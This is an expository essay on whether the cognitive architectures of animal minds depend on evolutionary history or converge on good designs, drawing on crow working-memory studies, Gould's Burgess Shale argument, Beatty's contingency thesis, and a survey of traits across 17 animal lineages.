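# Path dependence in the evolution of minds: does history or good design decide which cognitive architectures appear?

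## What path dependence means and what counts as a cognitive architecture

Path dependence in the evolution of minds is the idea that the brain a species evolves depends on which changes its ancestors happened to undergo, and in what order. The rival idea is that only a few designs for a capable mind work well, so natural selection brings separate lineages to much the same design whatever their history.

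A good first case is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, in crows and monkeys. Balakhonov and Rose (2017), in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*, tested two carrion crows on a task adapted from one designed for rhesus monkeys. The bird sees an array of coloured squares and, after a short delay, has to pick out the one whose colour has changed. The crows could hold about four items, much like the monkeys. Hahn, Balakhonov and colleagues (2021), in *Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations*, then recorded from 362 neurons in two crows doing this task. The median score was 96% correct when there was one square on the side of the screen where the change occurred, and 58% when there were three. The neurons also carried less information about each colour as the number of squares rose, and the pattern was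 virtually identical to earlier results from monkeys.

Yet the forebrains of mammals and birds differ in layout. The pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, forms a layered cortex in mammals, while the *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) on animal intelligence describes densely packed clusters in birds. Perhaps there are few good ways to run a working memory, and both lineages found the same one. Or perhaps each lineage used whatever forebrain it had inherited, and the similarity is shallower than it looks. Deciding between these explanations requires being clear about what it means for an outcome to depend on history and what makes two minds the same in design.

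### Two senses of contingency

An outcome is contingent when a different history would, or could, have produced a different outcome. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, the philosopher of biology John Beatty (2006) found two ideas of contingency in the work of the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who had imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again.

Beatty calls one sense unpredictability, meaning that indistinguishable ancestors in indistinguishable environments may still have different descendants. Selection alone does not determine the result, because mutations arise at random and in no fixed order. The other sense is causal dependence, meaning that different ancestors lead to different outcomes, even under similar selection. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a pelvis. The ancestor's body limited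 the variations that selection could act on.

Beatty combines chance and dependence on the past by calling a sequence of events contingent when the earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but not sufficient for it. Chance and dependence on the past also interact. If two populations acquire different mutations by luck, selection then has different variation to act on in each, so the early accident constrains later evolution.

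An outcome can depend causally on an earlier event and still be almost inevitable, if that event was itself very likely. Wong (2020), in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, imagines a bowl with two wells. A marble released on the left ends in the left well, and a marble released on the right ends in the right one, so the outcome depends on the release point. But if the person holding the marble is right-handed and nearly always releases it on the right, it was almost inevitable that the marble would end in the right well. Similarly, suppose that layered cortex could only have evolved from some peculiarity of an early mammal's forebrain. Whether mammals could easily have ended up with something else still depends on how likely that peculiarity was.

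### Starting points and paths

Dependence on the past can also mean dependence on where a process started or on what happened afterward. The philosopher Eric Desjardins drew this distinction. Ereshefsky (2014), in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, illustrates dependence on the starting point with radiation exposure at Chernobyl, where a person's chance of dying from the exposure depends largely on the dose. A process is sensitive to initial conditions when small differences at the start make large differences at the end. In a path-dependent process, later events also change the probability of the outcome, and their order can too.

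In Desjardins's version, the probability of an outcome depends on the path taken. Suppose a process meets two forks in a row, each with even odds, and reaches a certain endpoint only by taking one particular branch at each. At the outset, the chance of reaching that endpoint is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It rises to 1/2 if the process takes the right branch at the first fork and falls to zero if it takes the wrong one. This version doesn't require the outcome to be improbable, and Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and explanation*, point out that a historically contingent outcome can therefore be quite predictable. Calling a brain design contingent thus doesn't imply that it was a fluke.

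The standard picture of a process whose outcome doesn't depend on its history is a marble in a bowl with one low point. The marble rolls to the bottom wherever inside the lip it is released, and no one can tell from its final position where it started. Desjardins (2009), in his thesis *Historicity in biology*, treats retaining information from the past as the mark of a historical process, so the marble's roll doesn't count as one.

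The usual contrast is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. Two draws can go four ways:

| Draws | Probability | Urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3 red, 1 black |
| red, black | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 red, 2 black |
| black, red | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 2 red, 2 black |
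| black, black | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1 red, 3 black |

The even mixture can arise in two ways, so its probability is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, and the three possible mixtures are equally likely. The possible mixtures remain equally likely at every later stage. After *n* draws, any particular sequence containing *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so each of the *n* + 1 possible mixtures has probability 1/(*n* + 1). But in any single run the share of red settles, and it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1. It settles because each new ball matters less than the one before. After a thousand draws, one more ball shifts the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Every run begins with the same two balls, so the starting point can't explain why one run ends at 80% red and another at 37%.

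The social scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects to the common use of this urn as the model case. Drawing red then black leaves the same urn as drawing black then red. The result depends on which draws occurred and not on their order, so by Page's definition the urn is not strictly path-dependent. It becomes so if the first ball drawn goes back with ten more of its colour and every later ball with one more. Red then black now gives 11 red and 2 black, while black then red gives 2 red and 11 black. Epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present, is a source of such order effects in evolution. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, include the order in which mutations appear among the accidents that can make outcomes unrepeatable.

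Page also distinguishes history's effect on the next outcome from its effect on the long run. Suppose each drawn ball goes back with one of the *opposite* colour. Early draws still alter the odds of the following ones, but the share of red drifts towards one half in every run. Similarly, a lineage's history could be visible in every intermediate brain but have no effect on where the lineage ends up. A theorem about random processes gives three conditions that together make the long-run distribution of outcomes the same wherever the process began: there is a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and every state is reachable from every other. History can matter permanently only if at least one condition fails, although Page allows that a very large set of states can have much the same effect, because the process may take impossibly long to settle. Brains may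 not meet these conditions, since the number of possible brains is enormous and we would need evidence that a lineage can get from one working design to another.

### Inherited likeness, evolved likeness and good design

Two species may share a similar trait because they inherited it from a common ancestor, which is called homology, or because their lineages evolved it independently after an ancestor that lacked it, which is called convergence. Beatty discusses a well-studied example of convergence, the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. No species lives on more than one of these islands, yet each island has a short-legged species suited to narrow twigs and a longer-legged one suited to tree trunks and the ground. Deep homology is a mixed case, in which structures evolved separately but develop using genes or cell types inherited from a common ancestor.

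Balakhonov and Rose interpret the crow's memory capacity as a result of convergent evolution. The underlying computation is harder to classify as convergent or inherited. Hahn and colleagues explain the loss of information at higher loads by divisive normalization, in which the activity of surrounding neurons scales down each neuron's response. They also note that researchers commonly observe normalization across the animal kingdom. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had it, crows and monkeys may both have inherited it, and its presence in both would be weak evidence that it evolves repeatedly.

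Convergence is often taken as a sign of good design, but "good" can mean either viable or optimal. A viable design is good enough for its bearers to survive and reproduce, whether or not a better one exists. An optimal design is the best for a stated task, given stated trade-offs and limits. The path-dependence thesis requires only that several designs be viable and that lineages stay near whichever one they reach. The opposing argument usually relies on optimality and holds that if there are few best designs and selection reliably reaches them, they will recur. According to Wong, this argument can fail because several designs may be equally good, the necessary variations may not arise, or what counts as best may depend on accidents such as which other species are around.

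### Cognitive architecture and the three levels of comparison

*Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) defines cognition broadly as the mental processes behind perception, learning, decision-making and memory. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) defines a cognitive architecture as the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow available for building computations. Control flow is how information moves through a brain from sensation to action, including how one part of the brain influences another.

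Their example compares a nematode worm with a fruit fly. In the worm, signals run mostly one way, from the senses through a centre and out to the muscles, although some connections run backwards. In the fly, loops dominate, and the output of one stage returns to alter earlier ones. A pattern of activity can therefore keep circulating after the stimulus has gone, which makes new kinds of working memory possible. An architecture in this sense is more general than any particular ability, and it affects which abilities a lineage can evolve.

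Two minds can also match at one level and differ at another. The neuroscientist David Marr made it standard to distinguish the levels of function, algorithm and circuit. When someone adds up a shopping bill, the function is to get from the prices to the total. One algorithm adds the prices one by one, while another rounds each to the nearest pound and corrects at the end. The circuit is whatever physically carries out the steps, such as a brain or the chip in a till. Two shoppers can reach the same total by different algorithms, and a shopper and a till can follow the same algorithm on different hardware.

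On current evidence, the crow and the monkey match in function, at least on this task. They seem to share part of the algorithm, but much of the circuit differs. Matches in function call for some caution because performance also depends on how each animal was trained. In *Switch costs reveal vocal-specific executive demands during flexible action selection in crows* (2026), two crows produced calls on cue in median times of 0.85 and 1.57 seconds, faster than two macaques on a similar task. According to the study, differences in training history and task details may explain part of such gaps.

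Whether the crow and the monkey share an *architecture* depends on how coarsely we describe their brains. Barron and colleagues use a coarse description, sorting nervous systems into five types and putting birds and mammals in the same one, because they think the bird pallium probably does the same computational work as mammalian cortex. If the layers themselves count as part of the architecture, the crow and the monkey have different ones. A vague enough description will fit almost any pair of brains, so a claim that minds converge on one architecture is more informative the more differences it rules out.

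### Whether intelligence evolves, and in what form

How often intelligence evolves and whether it always takes the same form are separate questions. Intelligence might arise often with a different architecture each time, or it might be a rare accident that requires the same architecture wherever it occurs. *Time in mind* (2026), a review of research on the perception and memory of time, treats the abilities of corvids (the crow family) as robust evidence that complex cognition can evolve independently in distantly related vertebrates. This evidence bears on how readily intelligence evolves, but it doesn't settle whether there is a privileged architecture, one that any sufficiently capable mind would have to share or would tend to reach from almost any starting point.

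### When the lineages separated

How much we can learn about either question by comparing two brains depends partly on how long ago their lineages split and on what their common ancestor already had. The table gives approximate dates for the main groups in the debate. All except the last come from *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which combined genetic differences with dated fossils. For the cnidarian split and the split between vertebrates and the other two groups, the range runs between the paper's dates for the ancestors on either side.

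| Event | Millions of years ago |
|---|---|
| Comb jellies separate from the groups below | 616–595 if they branched off before sponges; about 591–578 if sponges went first |
| Cnidarians (jellyfish, corals, sea anemones) separate from the groups below | between 591 and 569 |
| Vertebrates separate from arthropods and molluscs | between 582 and 558 |
| Arthropods (insects, crustaceans, spiders) separate from molluscs (snails, octopuses) | 571–559 |
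| Last common ancestor of living vertebrates | 525–495 |
| Birds' lineage separates from mammals' | about 320 |

The bird–mammal date is the one *Time in mind* uses, but fossil footprints reported in *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) may push it back. Amniotes are the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals. The oldest dates are also uncertain. Most earlier analyses put the origin of animals before 635 million years ago, but Carlisle and colleagues got younger dates, 613 to 593 million years ago, mainly by reinterpreting and redating the fossils that calibrate the method. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence of sponge evolutionary history* (2026) puts the last common ancestor of living animals at a similar 617 to 606 million years ago.

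Biologists still dispute whether sponges or comb jellies, gelatinous sea animals that resemble jellyfish, were the first branch of the animal tree, and studies since 2008 have alternated between the two. In November 2025 Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published new support for sponges in the journal *Science*, but errors in the analysis invalidated the result. *Science*'s *Retraction* (2026) attributes part of the problem to an imbalance between the numbers of sponges and comb jellies in the data. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, consider the debate far from closed. Comb jellies have nerve cells and sponges have none, so if comb jellies branched off first, either nervous systems evolved more than once or the ancestors of sponges had a nervous system and lost it.

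## The case for contingency: evolution keeps whatever workable design a lineage reaches

Biologists who think history decides what form minds take usually start from how natural selection works. Selection favours whichever available variants do best at the time, without foresight, and it can only build on parts inherited from ancestors. So if several designs would work, a lineage should end up with whichever one its inheritance and luck led to, and its descendants should keep building on it.

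### Tinkering with inherited parts

*Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) provides the best-known analogy for this view, comparing selection to a tinkerer rather than an engineer. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and tools made for the job, and can get close to the best that current technology allows, while a tinkerer has no particular plan and makes something workable out of whatever is available.

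Jacob's main example, taken from the biologist Ernst Mayr, is the lung. Some freshwater fish in stagnant pools swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more oxygen, so selection favoured pouches in the gullet, and these evolved into lungs. Jacob thought that proteins evolve in a similar way. When a mutation duplicates a gene, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other accumulates changes that may eventually give it a new function.

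Engineers with the same problem may well agree on a solution, but Jacob expected tinkerers to find different ones. Animals form images using pinholes, lenses or bundles of tubes. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved lenses, but the light-sensitive cells in their retinas point in opposite directions, towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates. This example supports the case for good design equally well, because the two lineages independently arrived at nearly the same optics from different starting materials.

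Jacob's last example is the human brain. Following the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, he described a new neocortex poorly coordinated with the older emotional brain beneath it, and compared this to adding a jet engine to an old horse cart. That picture is out of date, because birds and other vertebrates also have a pallium, the region that includes the neocortex in mammals. Mammals therefore modified an inherited structure rather than adding a new one. Such modification is also tinkering, so Jacob's general point doesn't depend on MacLean's anatomy.

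Jacob also held that physical constraints matter most for simple things, such as molecules, and that history matters more as things get more complex. If so, brains are a likely place to find the effects of history. He thought the probability that life elsewhere would evolve into something resembling human beings was practically zero. But resembling a human being is a far more specific outcome than sharing a cognitive architecture, and Jacob accepted that chemistry might leave few ways to perform certain functions.

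### Gould's replay and the Burgess Shale

Gould was concerned with which lineages survive to supply the parts that, in Jacob's account, selection has to work on. His evidence in *Wonderful Life* (1989) came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of sea animals that he dated to about 530 million years ago, soon after the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main animal groups appear in the fossil record. The deposit is valuable because it preserves soft bodies. Gould cited an estimate that only 40% of the genera living on a modern shore could leave fossils, so ordinary rocks give a poor idea of the animals that once existed.

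In *Wonderful Life*, Gould estimated that fifteen to twenty Burgess Shale species belonged to no known group and probably deserved phyla of their own. A phylum is a basic body design, such as that of the arthropods or the molluscs. Gould believed that no new phylum had appeared in the 500 million years since. He concluded that animals had started with their greatest disparity, the range of anatomical difference between species, and had then lost much of it.

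Gould thought these losses were like a lottery, with little sign that the survivors were better adapted than the rest. One survivor was *Pikaia*, which he took to be the first known member of the chordates, the group that includes vertebrates. If *Pikaia* had died out, there might have been no vertebrates and so no vertebrate brains. Beatty points out in the 2017 essay *Replaying Life's Tape* that Gould's "key experiment" starts with all the Burgess animals still alive and asks whether another round of losses would leave the same groups. The starting conditions don't need to change, because chance alone could lead to different survivors.

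Gould extended the argument to human minds. Dresow (2023), in *Stray Thoughts on Contingency Following the MBL-ASU History of Biology Seminar*, describes the alternative histories in the last pages of Gould's book, in which complex cells never form, the soft-bodied animals from before the Cambrian don't die out, or different body designs survive. Each time, Gould concludes that nothing like a human mind appears. Dresow thinks that only "gossamer threads of intuition" hold this argument together. That seems fair, because to be confident that no other lineage would have evolved a capable mind, we would have to know what the descendants of the extinct lineages would have been like.

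Like Mayr's argument from the rarity of high intelligence, Gould's what-ifs are about whether a human-like mind appears at all, so they don't show whether a capable mind from some other lineage would have had a different architecture.

### Beatty on rules that evolution can break

Beatty (1995) argues in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that some generalisations about living things belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from them. The rest are distinctively biological and describe results of evolution that could have been otherwise. Laws of nature are supposed to hold necessarily, so Beatty concludes that biology has no laws of its own.

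He explains the difference with a standard example from the philosophy of science. Suppose that no solid sphere of enriched uranium or gold is 100 metres across. The uranium sphere couldn't exist, because that much uranium would far exceed the critical mass. Nothing we know about gold rules out a sphere that size, and there just doesn't happen to be one. Beatty thinks the regularities of biology are like the one about gold.

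The Krebs cycle is a series of eight reactions by which most oxygen-using organisms get energy from food. Chemistry explains why these reactions occur when the right ingredients and enzymes are present at the right temperature. But organisms need particular genes to make the enzymes, so the cycle is common because of evolution, and some organisms bypass part of it. The biochemist Hans Krebs argued that the alternatives use energy less efficiently. That might explain why selection favoured the cycle, but it wouldn't make the cycle a law of nature.

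Beatty argues that evolution can produce different results from the same starting point even *under the same selection pressures*. This is a stronger claim than that a biological rule can fail when conditions change and selection stops favouring the trait. One reason he gives is that mutations don't arise in proportion to their usefulness. Another is functional equivalence, where quite different designs do the same job. His example is Darwin's orchids, which probably descend from one ancestral species and all need insects to carry their pollen. Some lure insects close enough to attach pollen to them, while others shoot it at them. Wong's *This View of Contingent Life* adds a case from the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson, who found that antelope horns vary greatly in shape and size with no real difference in function.

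The philosophers Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that a rule with exceptions may just be badly stated. If we add the right conditions, such as the circumstances in which selection favours the trait, the exceptions fall outside the rule. Beatty's answer again relies on functional equivalence. Biologists expect warm-blooded animals to be larger in colder climates, because large bodies lose heat more slowly. But thick fur and burrowing also keep an animal warm, so a population under pressure to conserve heat may not evolve larger bodies. We could remove the exceptions by specifying the genes and every chemical step from the genes to the trait, but in Beatty's view the rule would then belong to chemistry rather than biology.

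The claim that every capable mind has a certain architecture is like the rule about gold if it only describes what evolved brains happen to share. But the other side can reply that there may be only one good way to organise memory and control with limited energy and wiring, in which case the claim is more like the rule about uranium. Beatty's thesis can't settle this, since it exempts mathematics and physics and applies only to generalisations that already depend on evolution.

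### The argument applied to minds

None of the three writers puts the case about cognitive architecture in quite this form, but their arguments combine roughly as follows:

1. Selection can act only on variants of what a lineage already has.
2. Chance events affect what a lineage has. They include which useful mutation arises first and which lineages survive a mass extinction.
3. More than one cognitive architecture is viable for a capable mind, and evolution can reach more than one of them.
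4. Once a lineage depends on a viable architecture, its descendants rarely change to another.
5. Therefore the architecture of a capable mind depends on its lineage's history, and a different history could well have produced a capable mind with a different architecture.

Premises 1 to 4 are all empirical, but some are better supported than others. Hardly anyone disputes that selection works on inherited variants or that chance has some effect. The size of that effect is an open question, which biologists can test on a small scale by replaying evolution in the laboratory.

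The argument depends mostly on the claims that several architectures are viable and that lineages stay with the one they have. Orchids and antelope horns show that evolution often finds different designs that work equally well, but a mind has many more functions than a flower. Engineers could help test the first claim by building a second architecture that works.

Beatty discusses the genetic code as a good example of lineages keeping a design they have reached. The code matches stretches of DNA to the building blocks of proteins, and it is nearly the same in all living things. Francis Crick suggested that it began as an accident and then became fixed, because any later change would have altered a great many working proteins at once. A brain architecture might become fixed in the same way if enough other abilities came to depend on it, but we would have to study brains to find out whether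 that has happened.

### The dispute over the fossils

Gould's critics first challenged his account of the Burgess animals. Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the fossils Gould had praised, came to believe that a replay of evolution would give much the same results, and he attacked Gould's interpretation in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998). *Cambrian Conflict* (1998), a review of the book in American Scientist, called Gould's interpretation "highly contentious".

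Palaeontologists have since placed many of the strangest animals on early side branches of the lineages that lead to living groups. They now usually place *Opabinia*, which had five eyes and a long flexible snout, near the base of the arthropods. A 2025 essay by Dresow on the blog Extinct aims to explain why this fossil is less puzzling than it used to be. Wong attributes this wider change in classification to new fossils from China and Greenland, numerical measures of anatomy, and the grouping of animals by the order in which their lineages branched. In 1992 Derek Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills found that Cambrian arthropods were not clearly more varied in anatomy than living ones.

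Gould had already replied to the reclassification in 1991, arguing that an animal's place on the family tree doesn't tell us how unusual its anatomy was. An animal can be related to the arthropods and still differ from living arthropods more than they differ from one another. This is a reasonable answer to the reclassification, but it doesn't address the measurements, and Gould's claim that disparity peaked in the Cambrian looks doubtful.

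The replay argument may not need the claim that Cambrian animals were more varied than animals are today. In *The Neo-Gouldian Argument for Evolutionary Contingency*, Wong concludes that lower Cambrian disparity doesn't by itself undermine the argument. This seems right, since the argument only requires that the Burgess animals were varied enough for evolution to have gone differently if a different set had survived. Wong's objection is that Gould never explicitly justified treating survival as an indiscriminate lottery. He thinks the most plausible repair is to appeal to mass extinctions.

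### Why the source of contingency matters

McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, explain why Gould needs something like the lottery. He wanted to show that natural selection within local populations doesn't explain the large-scale history of life. But selection itself produces contingent results. For example, a trait spreads by selection only if offspring inherit it, and whether it helps depends on where the population already lives. Showing that history could have gone differently was therefore not enough, and Gould had to identify particular processes that affect the outcome and that local selection can't account for.

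The same is true of brains. Suppose birds and mammals have different forebrains because their ancestors faced different demands. The difference would depend on history, yet selection would explain it, and each forebrain might be the best design for its circumstances. An argument that history *overrides* good design has to rest on something other than selection, such as the order of mutations or an extinction unrelated to fitness.

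There is good evidence for extinctions of roughly this kind. In *Mass extinctions and macroevolution*, Jablonski (2005) compared ordinary periods with mass extinctions, mainly using marine fossils. In the 140 million years before the end-Cretaceous extinction, genera of burrowing filter-feeders such as cockles lasted longer than genera that lived on the surface, such as scallops, though differences in how well their shells fossilise may account for part of this gap. But the two groups suffered about equally in each of three mass extinctions, including the end-Cretaceous one.

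Survival wasn't random, however. Genera that lived over a wide area usually did better, although sea urchins and their relatives at the end of the Cretaceous seem to be an exception. So what helped a group survive often had little to do with the adaptations that selection had favoured in normal times. That is close to what Gould needed, but the five mass extinctions Jablonski discusses all came after the Cambrian, so they don't show that the losses among the Burgess animals were a lottery. We also can't tell from shells whether a group's type of brain affected its chances.

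McConwell and Currie also think that the source of a convergence matters. Most mammals have two pigments for colour vision, but apes, many monkeys and some marsupials, including the quokka, have three. Primates and marsupials evolved the third pigment separately, but this is weaker evidence against Gould than it first appears, because both lineages inherited similar developmental machinery from a common ancestor and may have evolved the pigment for different reasons. It may have helped early primates find ripe fruit, while quokkas eat grass, leaves and shrubs and probably had no fruit-eating ancestors. Cuttlefish depend heavily on vision and are very good at camouflage, yet they appear to be colour-blind. McConwell and Currie suspect that the cuttlefish lineage lacked what was needed to evolve colour vision.

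If so, colour vision recurred where history had made it easy, which counts in Gould's favour. They admit that the cuttlefish part is speculative and that one trait can't support a general conclusion. A third pigment may also help quokkas in some way that no one has identified. But the same reasoning applies to the working-memory limit that crows and monkeys share. That limit is evidence for good design only if the two lineages didn't inherit the computation behind it.

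### Could the outcome have been avoided?

Wong argues that a contingent outcome must also have been avoidable, meaning that it fails to evolve in at least one of the scenarios under consideration. Dependence on an earlier event isn't enough, as the marble in the two-well bowl illustrates.

Wong calls the probability that a lineage follows a given route the route's trajectory propensity, which he calculates by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A long route can therefore be very unlikely even if each step is likely. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the ones before, have only a 35% chance of all occurring. If each step has a 99% chance, the chance of all ten occurring is 90%. This helps explain why Gould's long list of what-ifs makes the human mind seem so improbable.

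But the calculation covers only one route. If many routes lead to the same outcome, that outcome can be likely even though each route is unlikely. To conclude from Gould's what-ifs that an architecture is contingent, one would also have to show that few other routes lead to it, and believers in convergence deny this.

On Wong's account, contingency comes in degrees. An outcome is contingent if its probability lies between 0 and 1 across a stated range of scenarios, so calling a brain design contingent makes sense only if we specify which replays of evolution we mean. Layered cortex might be almost certain to evolve in replays that start with the earliest mammals but very unlikely in those that start with the animals of the Burgess Shale.

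## The case for convergence: few designs work, so lineages keep finding them

Biologists who emphasise convergence think many evolutionary routes lead to the same outcomes, because few designs work well and selection can reach them from many starting points.

### Conway Morris and McGhee

Conway Morris made this case in *Life's Solution* (2003). He thinks that life may seldom get started, but that something like human intelligence is very likely to evolve once complex life exists. He argues that almost all the possible ways of building an organism would fail, but that selection leads lineages to the few that work, much as Polynesian voyagers found Easter Island despite its small size and the vastness of the Pacific. As evidence he collects many convergences, including the lens eyes of octopuses and vertebrates and the intelligence of dolphins and apes.

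The palaeontologist George McGhee makes a similar argument in *Convergent Evolution* (2011). According to Klimentidis's review *On the Limits of Diversity* (2012), the book's theme is that several forces limit the diversity of life. The planet has a finite number of ecological niches, and many organisms exploit each one. Dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles), for example, both evolved flippers after their ancestors left the land for the sea. Water resists all fast swimmers in the same way, so few body shapes suit fast swimming.

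The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The laws of physics are the same for every lineage, and for many tasks they leave only a few designs that work well.
2. Many lineages face the same tasks, because the number of ecological niches is limited.
3. Selection can reach those designs from many different starting points.
4. Therefore separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same designs, and most accidents of history make little difference in the end.

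This argument applies to minds only if intelligence is also a task that few architectures do well.

A design that keeps evolving must be workable, useful and reachable, so each convergence is some evidence for all three premises. But a list of successes doesn't show how often lineages with the same task found a different design, or none. McGhee tabulates the lineages that evolved each trait, but a full test would also count the lineages that didn't. Stayton (2015) adds in *What does convergent evolution mean?* that researchers define, measure and explain convergence inconsistently, which weakens their conclusions about the limits on evolution. The examples of intelligence are also mostly matches in function, and dolphins and apes could solve similar problems with different architectures.

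Conway Morris's criticism of Gould also creates a difficulty for his own case for convergence. Powell and Mariscal (2015) point out in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that body designs can prevail on merit only if they compete with a wide range of others. If Cambrian animals were less varied than Gould believed, many possible designs never competed, and we can't conclude that the survivors were better.

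### Why brains might have few good designs

Brains are a promising case for the first premise because they need so much energy. A human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, in *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), explain much of the layout of brains as a way of saving energy, space and time. If every lineage has to save these, there may be forced solutions, meaning designs that any large, fast brain has to adopt whatever its ancestry.

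Wiring is the simplest example. If every neuron in a brain of *n* neurons sent a fibre to every other, there would be *n*(*n* − 1) fibres. A thousand neurons would need 999,000, and ten thousand would need almost 100 million. A large brain therefore has to leave out most of the possible connections and keep most of the rest short by placing cells that communicate a lot near each other.

Signal delay also favours placing connected cells close together. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but without insulation, speed rises only with the square root of a fibre's diameter, while volume rises with the square of the diameter. Doubling the speed takes a fibre four times as thick, with 16 times the volume. With the fatty insulation called myelin, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so doubling it takes about four times the volume. Shortening the distance between cells saves both time and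 space.

Sterling and Laughlin also think a brain should send only the information it needs, at the lowest rate that works. Lateral inhibition is one way to send less. Each active cell damps its neighbours, so evenly lit areas produce a weak signal and edges a strong one. Keffer Hartline discovered lateral inhibition in the horseshoe crab, an arthropod, and vertebrate retinas use it too.

These resource demands favour general arrangements such as short connections but leave room for different circuits, since layers and clusters can both keep connected cells close together. In *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, Klein (2022) asks why complex architectures evolve when a simpler, formally equivalent one would suffice. He argues that brains operate under intense competition for resources, and that a network with loops can be favoured when it uses existing resources more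 efficiently. If he is right, the case for a single best architecture depends on the resources each one uses rather than on what it can compute. But resource demands vary with an animal's size, speed and way of life, so the most efficient architecture may vary too.

### A survey of 17 lineages

The broadest recent evidence comes from *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition*, for which Coombs and Trestman (2025) searched the literature for 35 traits of body, senses, brain, movement and behaviour in 17 animal lineages. They started from the premise that complex brains and cognition have evolved in only three of them: vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). The other 14 were sponges, comb jellies, cnidarians and 11 phyla of bilaterians, animals with matching left and right sides at some stage of life.

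Some of the traits, such as nerve cells and striated muscle, turned out to be widespread. Eleven were intermediate, and nine "advanced" traits occurred in all three complex lineages and in at most one other:

| Advanced trait | Other lineage that has it |
|---|---|
| Flexible limbs | Echinoderms (brittle stars) |
| Moving at 1 metre per second or faster | Cnidarians (box jellyfish) |
| High-resolution eyes | Annelids (segmented worms) |
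| Layered brain regions for vision | Annelids |
| Mobile eyes | Annelids |
| Sense of rotation in three dimensions | None |
| Building structures | Annelids |
| Foraging from a home base | None |
| Unlimited associative learning | None |

Unlimited associative learning is a set of abilities that let an animal learn new, goal-directed ways to deal with objects. Coombs and Trestman call the first six traits in the table pivotal because they think these traits made complex cognition possible. Only the sense of rotation is exclusive to the three lineages, so the whole combination of traits sets them apart.

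All six traits help an animal use vision to guide rapid movement. When an animal with sharp eyes turns quickly, the image blurs unless its eyes move to compensate, and the sense of rotation triggers that movement. Sharp eyes also require about a thousand times as much processing from the brain as blurry ones, according to an estimate by the vision researcher Dan-Eric Nilsson. Layers of cells reduce this information to useful features such as edges and directions of motion. In arthropods and cephalopods these layers are in the optic lobes, while in vertebrates they are in the retina, which Coombs and Trestman count as part of the brain.

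Good eyesight also gives an animal time to plan. An animal that needs a metre to stop will hit obstacles it detects only half a metre away, but if it can see ten metres ahead, it can choose whether to brake, turn or carry on. Coombs and Trestman infer that controlling complex movements in three dimensions laid the neural groundwork for more advanced cognition.

One proposal is that the three lineages went through a similar series of transitions, from nerve cells and muscle to a two-sided body with a brain, then paired appendages, and finally flexible limbs with sharp eyes. Arthropods had jointed legs by about 510 million years ago, while vertebrates evolved limbs with wrists and digits only about 360 million years ago. If both lineages reached the same combination at such different times, it probably didn't depend on conditions that existed only briefly.

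Coombs and Trestman also suggest that traits tend to evolve together. They divided the 17 lineages into 65 classes and rated the complexity of each class's body, vision and brain. All three ratings matched in 38 classes, and all three differed in only two. But related classes inherit many of the same traits, so the sample contains far fewer than 65 independent cases.

The annelids came closest to joining the three. They have all 11 intermediate traits and four of the nine advanced ones, mostly because of the errant polychaetes, a group of mobile bristleworms that includes ambush predators. These worms have paired but unjointed appendages. Coombs and Trestman found no data on whether they are capable of unlimited associative learning, and accept that the "big three" could become the "big four". Fossils suggest that annelids of about 500 million years ago had more complex nervous systems than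 some living ones. The lineage may therefore have acquired more of the advanced traits and later lost them, in which case a lineage that reaches this design may not keep it.

### What the critics said

Some commentators questioned whether the three lineages belong together. Markowitsch and Staniloiu (2025), in *There is more diversity than unity within and between the three "cognitively complex lineages"*, argue that species in these lineages differ hugely in brains and cognition, and that perhaps only some vertebrates have sophisticated memory. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, reply that the similarities may matter just as much. For instance, all vertebrates except hagfish have the same five main brain structures. This is a fair defence of treating vertebrates as one lineage, but it doesn't show that a bee and a chimpanzee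 have the same kind of mind.

Merker (2025), in *On modes of learning in apex cognition*, objects to how the survey classifies learning and doubts that the evidence is strong enough to credit all three lineages with unlimited associative learning. Coombs and Trestman concede that their categories are too broad and that they should have mapped each form of learning separately. The concession matters because unlimited associative learning is one of only two behavioural traits that they found in the three lineages and nowhere else.

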